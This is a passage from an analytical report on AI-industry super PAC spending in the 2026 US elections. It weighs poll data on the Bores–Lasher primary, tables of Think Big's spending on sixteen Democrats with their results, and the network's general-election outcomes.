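Some of Bores' allies argue that the attacks backfired. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the network got involved, and that the backlash lifted him "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin also noticed that the network did not celebrate. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that Vlasto, asked about the loss, said only that the network would keep supporting candidates who favor a national framework.

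The polls give this argument only partial support. The earliest of ten published polls did put Bores at 9%, but it dates from early February, two months after Think Big's first advertisement. Lasher was at 8% in the same poll, and he rose too. Polls from the same firm are the easiest to compare:

| Pollster | Dates (2026) | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen Cooperman | 4–9 February | 9% | 8% | 23% |
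| Schoen Cooperman | 22–25 February | 11% | 6% | 23% |
| GQR | 25 February – 2 March | 11% | 11% | 25% |
| GQR | 12–14 May | 26% | 23% | 14% |
| Hart Research | 9–13 March | 19% | 14% | 22% |
| Hart Research | 6–9 May | 21% | 20% | 17% |

In GQR's polls, Bores gained 15 points and Lasher gained 12. In Hart's polls, Lasher gained more than Bores. Think Big was not attacking Lasher, so a backlash cannot explain his rise. Both men were little-known assemblymen who became better known as the vote approached, while Schlossberg faded, and this probably explains part of Bores's rise too.

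Bores became a front-runner with very little advertising of his own. His campaign told The Verge (2026) that it bought its first advertisements on 11 May, nearly seven months after he entered the race. Until then, voters heard about him from news coverage, Think Big and, after mid-February, Public First, and it's hard to say how much each contributed. In Hart's March poll, Bores led Lasher by 38% to 24% among voters who knew all four main candidates. The attention may have helped him, but voters who knew all four by March follow politics closely and may have preferred him anyway.

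The last weeks are more informative, because Think Big did most of its spending then. An Emerson College poll in mid-May put Lasher at 22% and Bores at 20%, with 32% undecided, which Jewish Insider (2026) described as a small lead. By primary day Lasher had gained 17 points and Bores 15, so the gap grew by two points, well within the poll's margin of error. Support for Bores therefore did not visibly collapse during Think Big's heaviest advertising. Those ads may still have lost him votes that Public First's ads won back.

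Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up two comparisons. The first is with a race in which the network never targeted Bores. He would have gone without Larsen's money (by Larsen's own account), most of his national publicity, and probably much of Public First's money, so the network's decision to target him may well have helped him overall. The second is with a race in which Think Big stopped advertising but everyone else spent the same money. Bores would probably have done better in that race, perhaps well enough to win.

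The spending in support of Bores also exposed him to criticism. Vlasto argued that Anthropic and its investors were trying to buy the seat, and Bores's opponents repeated the argument. Schlossberg told Bores that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". If voters disliked seeing AI money on either side, the network could have hurt Bores simply by provoking its rival into spending.

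Better evidence could separate these effects. A poll from before December 2025 would show how much support Bores started with. Think Big also sent direct mail, and if it left some households off its lists at random, comparing their votes or opinions with those of households that received the mail would measure the mail's effect. Pollsters could ask people who decided in June what they had seen and which candidates they had considered. Precinct results are less useful because television advertising reached the whole district at once. Think Big also paid for polling, so it may know more than it has published.

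Based on the public evidence, Think Big might have tipped a close race, but nobody has shown that it did. *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (*The Verge*, 2026), published after the vote, called the contest between the two AI companies a draw.

### Will other legislators take the warning?

The network opposed Bores, but the winner, Lasher, also supports AI regulation. He co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers, and Bores told *The New Yorker* that he could not name a policy on which the two disagreed. Before the vote, Brad Carson of Public First said that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that Carson's own side would win either way. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. He won the seat in November.

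Attack spending can deter other politicians even if the super PAC doesn't get the result it wanted in the race. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that these super PACs are partly signaling to other politicians. A legislator who leads on AI regulation without the industry's input can expect Leading the Future to attack and Public First to offer support. Carson wanted candidates to know that they need not fear a "Death Star" arriving to destroy them, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. His network kept that promise in Manhattan by spending about $13 million. A state legislator in a less famous race might doubt that they would get the same help.

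Bores sponsored the RAISE Act and made AI regulation central to his campaign. Lasher co-sponsored it but campaigned mainly on other issues, and the network did not target him. A cautious politician could conclude that it is safe to vote for AI regulation but risky to become known for it. That would suit the network, because AI bills need politicians willing to write them and push them through.

Early signs suggest that the warning has not worked everywhere. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, refused to drop an AI transparency bill when the White House pressed him to, campaigned against AI super PAC money, and won his race on the same day that Bores lost. The network also became more cautious after New York and spent little in competitive races that autumn. But one case in Utah is weak evidence about legislators elsewhere, and those who were deterred would be hard to identify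 because they would never introduce a bill. The number of legislators willing to be lead sponsors of AI safety bills in the 2027 sessions will be a better test.

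## Which Democrats did Think Big support, and how did they fare?

Think Big spent $10.64 million supporting sixteen Democrats in the 2026 elections. Eleven were sitting members of Congress, most of them in safe seats, and the other five sought open seats. At least thirteen of the sixteen appear to have won. The only certain loser was Jesse Jackson Jr., who was defeated in a Chicago primary. Think Big spent $1.43 million on him, more than it spent on any of the others.

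Transformer's tracker, which draws on FEC filings, gives these sums as of 1 December 2026:

| Candidate | Seat | Think Big's spending | Primary | General election | Competitive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesse Jackson Jr. | Illinois, open | $1.43 million | Lost | – | Primary |
| Melissa Bean | Illinois, open | $1.14 million | Won | Won† | Primary |
| Ben McAdams | Utah, open | $1.13 million | Won† | Won† | Primary |
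| Ritchie Torres | New York, incumbent | $1.12 million | Won | Won | No |
| Joe Morelle | New York, incumbent | $985,529 | Won† | Won† | No |
| Dan Koh | Massachusetts, open | $705,313 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Primary |
| Greg Stanton | Arizona, incumbent | $651,747 | Won† | Won† | No |
| Rob Menendez | New Jersey, incumbent | $638,280 | Won† | Won† | No |
| Jimmy Panetta | California, incumbent | $599,280 | Won† | Won† | No |
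| Emilia Sykes | Ohio, incumbent | $388,674 | Won† | Won† | No |
| Steven Horsford | Nevada, incumbent | $374,318 | Won† | Won† | No |
| Jared Moskowitz | Florida, incumbent | $309,574 | Won | Won | General |
| Jeremy Moss | Michigan, open | $294,613 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Primary |
| Val Hoyle | Oregon, incumbent | $292,419 | Won† | Won† | No |
| Yvette Clarke | New York, incumbent | $289,695 | Won† | Won† | No |
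| Marilyn Strickland | Washington, incumbent | $288,114 | Won† | Won† | No |

A dagger marks a win inferred from overall counts. CNBC found that, by early July, Jackson was the only candidate backed by the network who had lost a primary. After the general election, *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) named three losing candidates backed by the network, all Republicans, and placed the network's wins in safe seats and in Moskowitz's Florida district. Koh and Moss had primaries after CNBC's count, and Gage names neither.

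Endorsements do not always come with advertising. By August, Leading the Future had also endorsed 18 candidates outside congressional races, its main focus, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

### The open primaries

Jackson represented part of Chicago in Congress from 1995 until 2012, when he resigned during a federal investigation. He later went to prison for spending about $750,000 of campaign money on himself, as The Blaze recounts. In 2026 he ran for his old seat against nine other Democrats.

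Think Big supported Jesse Jackson Jr. because he had spoken in favor of AI and had no record of opposing it, according to the Chicago Sun-Times article *As artificial intelligence PAC supports Jesse Jackson Jr., his campaign welcomes AI* (2026). Two of his rivals, state senators Robert Peters and Willie Preston, had voted to regulate AI, and Peters co-chaired the state's task force on generative AI. A third, county commissioner Donna Miller, wanted "thoughtful federal regulation".

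Miller won on 17 March with 40.4% against Jackson's 29%, and Peters finished a distant third. Miller had far more outside help than Jackson. A group affiliated with AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, spent nearly $4.5 million on advertising for her, about three times what Think Big spent on Jackson, according to Axios' *AIPAC finally notches some Democratic primary wins* (2026). Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, spent more than $800,000 attacking Peters, which could have helped either of his main rivals.

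Reports differ on whether AI money also opposed Jackson. Brown (2026), in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*, wrote that he faced about $1 million in attacks from Jobs and Democracy, Public First's super PAC for Democratic races. But the group had withdrawn its plan, according to a Politico story reposted by politicalnewsz1 as *Bobby Rush’s voice gets AI boost in Jesse Jackson Jr. campaign ad* (2026). It had announced the spending on the day of a memorial service for Jackson's father, the civil rights leader. The Congressional Black Caucus objected, and two days later the group canceled the plan in a new filing. Transformer records no AI super PAC money against Jackson, so he lost without the rival network attacking him.

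Think Big did better in the Chicago suburbs, where it supported Melissa Bean, who was also trying to return to Congress. She had served three terms and then spent more than a decade in banking. Roll Call (2026) reported that Bean had 32% and the technology entrepreneur Junaid Ahmed had 26.5% when the Associated Press called the eight-person race. The seat is safe for Democrats, so the primary mattered more than the general election.

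Bean's victory is weak evidence for the power of AI money, because other groups spent far more than Think Big to help her. Elect Chicago Women, which The American Prospect (2026) identified as a front for AIPAC, spent $3.3 million supporting her. Another group spent $700,000 portraying Ahmed as a rich ally of Elon Musk. Think Big accounted for 22% of the three groups' spending, and a crypto super PAC also supported Bean.

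Illinois voters heard little about AI from this advertising. Brown found that the AI and crypto groups mostly promised to fight President Trump and support liberal policies. Their advertisements presented Bean, a centrist, as a progressive fighter. Adam Green of the Progressive Change Campaign Committee, which works to elect candidates opposed to corporate power, complained that corporate-funded groups were portraying their candidates as "fearless progressives".

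In Utah, Think Big began advertising for Ben McAdams, a former congressman, on 9 June, only two weeks before the primary, according to an FEC filing. Television and streaming accounted for $499,907 of the first $566,407 it spent. Its spending on McAdams then doubled to a final $1.13 million. The ads used the message about fighting MAGA and did not mention AI.

Think Big's campaign for Dan Koh in Massachusetts was also concentrated near the end of the race. In an FEC filing on 21 August, less than two weeks before the primary, Think Big reported spending $606,205 on him. It spent $215,803 on direct mail, $195,000 on digital advertising, and smaller sums on television, text messages and placement fees. Of the total, $510,803 came from the money that Think Big had advanced to Lantern in February. A second supplier, Manhattan Strategies LLC of New York, accounted for only $650.

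### Why these candidates?

The eleven incumbents received $5.94 million, or 56% of the money for Democrats. Most would have kept their seats in November without it. Five of the sixteen candidates received between $288,000 and $310,000 each, which looks more like a standard amount than one based on each campaign's needs.

The network also did not require its candidates to oppose regulation. Hoyle, Menendez and Torres had all said that AI needs regulating when it endorsed them, citing concerns including privacy, security, jobs and the environment, according to Axios' *Scoop*. A Democrat can support a single national standard and still want much stricter rules than Andreessen Horowitz does.

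Helping a safe incumbent cannot add a friendly vote to Congress, so the network most likely wanted goodwill. It needs Democrats who will accept some preemption, and a member who has received half a million dollars of free advertising may be more willing to hear its case. CNBC pointed to the crypto industry as the model, since Congress passed a major law on stablecoins (digital currencies tied to assets such as the dollar) after Fairshake's spending in 2024.

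Money can also matter more in a safe seat than the November result suggests, because a primary challenger may be the only serious threat. The clearest case is Torres, whom AI and crypto super PACs together spent $2.84 million supporting, all but $5,000 of it in the primary, according to White, in *Election results*. Menendez and Hoyle were also endorsed before their primaries.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes a "back the winners" strategy, in which super PACs spread fairly small sums across races their candidates were always going to win. This rewards loyalty and raises the success rate the groups can advertise. White documents the practice mainly among crypto groups, but Think Big's list of candidates fits it well.

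### Success rates

Think Big's record depends heavily on what one counts. Koh's and Moss's results are unconfirmed, so each rate below is a range. The lower figure applies if both lost and the higher if both won.

Of the 16 candidates Think Big supported, 13 to 15 won. Its record is a little worse by dollars because it spent the most on Jackson, who lost. Of the $10.64 million total, $8.21 million certainly or very probably went to winners. The rest was $1.43 million for Jackson and $1 million for Koh and Moss.

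The competitive races were the five open primaries and Moskowitz's general election. Think Big spent $5.01 million on them, and $2.58 million of that supported Bean, McAdams and Moskowitz, who won.

| Measure | Sixteen Democrats supported | With Bores's defeat as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 81–94% | 82–94% |
| Dollars | 77–87% | 87–92% |
| Dollars in competitive races | 51–71% | 82–89% |

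The Bores race hardly affects the first row, where he is one of seventeen candidates. In the last row, it changes a mediocre record into a good one, because Think Big spent more against him than in all its other competitive races combined. The race counts as a success in the narrow sense that Think Big wanted him to lose and he did. But it is a poor measure of the money's influence, given the doubts about what decided that primary, and it doesn't measure Think Big's skill at picking winners. The 51–71% range is a better measure of that skill, although six races are too few to support a firm conclusion.

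Larger samples show the same pattern. White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, assessed spending by AI and crypto super PACs in primaries for 88 seats. The super PACs got the result they wanted in 80 of them (91%), but only 72% of their money was spent on the winning side. Fairshake boasted of winning about 92% of its races in 2026. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

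White is a critic of both industries, and this shows in her interpretation, but her spending figures match Transformer's totals from FEC filings to within rounding. Her project's percentages for the network work out to about $10.5 million supporting Democrats and $8.3 million opposing Bores, compared with Transformer's $10.64 million and $8.16 million. She uses outside ratings to decide which races were competitive, counting those rated "toss-up" or "lean" and treating "likely" and "solid" seats as having a favorite.

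The filings contain at least one apparent mistake. On 11 June, Think Big reported spending $68,039 on mail and text messages under Torres's name but in Morelle's district, and the entry's running total continued from Morelle's earlier spending (FEC), so the money was almost certainly for Morelle. A tracker that sorts by name would credit it to Torres unless Think Big corrected the entry. Both men won, so the success rates would not change.

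### Opposition among Democrats

Jackson's campaign welcomed the support. His spokesman, John Digles, told The American Prospect that underserved communities "must not miss another economic shift" and accused some rivals of promoting "regressive fear". Jackson also ran an advertisement that used AI to restore the voice of Bobby Rush, a former congressman whose vocal cords were damaged by cancer. The campaign said it had planned the advertisement before Think Big got involved.

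Peters made the money an issue, calling the spending by AIPAC, AI and crypto groups "a national crisis that is eroding trust in our politics". He lost the primary, but Fairshake was attacking him and his opponents had much more outside support, so his defeat is weak evidence of how voters felt about AI money.

Opposition then became more organized. More than 170 organizers and staffers signed a letter against the network's money, and opponents promoted a pledge to refuse it. The progressive group Demand Progress launched AI Money Watch, a website that uses FEC filings to show which candidates Leading the Future supports, Common Dreams reported. The Guardrails Alliance, the committee that had made videos for Bores, told reporters it aimed to make AI money "politically toxic". In the general election, the Guardrails Alliance spent against four Republicans and one Democrat, Representative Jimmy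 Gomez of California, and Gage reports that all five lost. Gomez was not one of Think Big's sixteen.

By autumn many Democratic candidates were attacking the technology industry in their advertising. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found such messages from 125 Democratic campaigns for Congress or governor, compared with 28 Republican ones. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the industry, searched television captions and online advertising libraries from July to October for phrases such as "data center" and "big tech". These terms are broad, so the count measures hostility to technology companies in general. Only some of the advertisements were about AI super PACs, including one in North Carolina that attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout for having their support.

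The issue was less dangerous for Think Big's own candidates. Few of them had a close race in November, and their Republican opponents could not easily attack them over money from a network that also funded Republicans.

### The general election

The network made four endorsements in September but stayed out of most close contests. According to *Wired*, cited in Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, the network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs, including Public First's, had gone to contested general election races. Observers told him the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become.

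The largest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where the network supported the Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Estimates of the network's spending there vary:

- Gage gives $3.2 million, from FEC filings.
- White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, gives nearly $4.1 million, including Graham's primary runoff.
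- Stan gives $4.8 million.

Stan's figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that the network spent mostly on safe seats. If all $4.8 million went to the general election, spending on Graham alone made up almost half of the $10 million. Adding the $590,428 that American Mission spent on Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana, would bring the share spent on competitive races to more than half. Either "mostly" refers to the number of seats, or much of the money for Graham was spent on the runoff.

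Flint also lost, as did Buckhout in North Carolina. Gage counts these as the network's competitive races and concludes that it lost all three. Buckhout may not belong in that count, because White found that the network's $509,000 supported her in the primary, which she won. Moskowitz's victory may belong in it, since Gage lists it separately from the safe seats and Public First had supported a Republican, Scott Singer, for the same district. If Moskowitz is included and Buckhout is left out, the network won one of three competitive races.

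Party explains much of the difference between Think Big's results and those of American Mission, which supported Republicans. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and most of the Republicans that Public First supported also lost. The difference is therefore weak evidence of how well either committee spent its money.

Some people close to the donors had lost faith in the spending before the general election. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reports. At that point he could only have been judging the primaries and the public reaction to them.

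Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future answered that it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 would "show who actually cares". It had more than $20 million left after the election.
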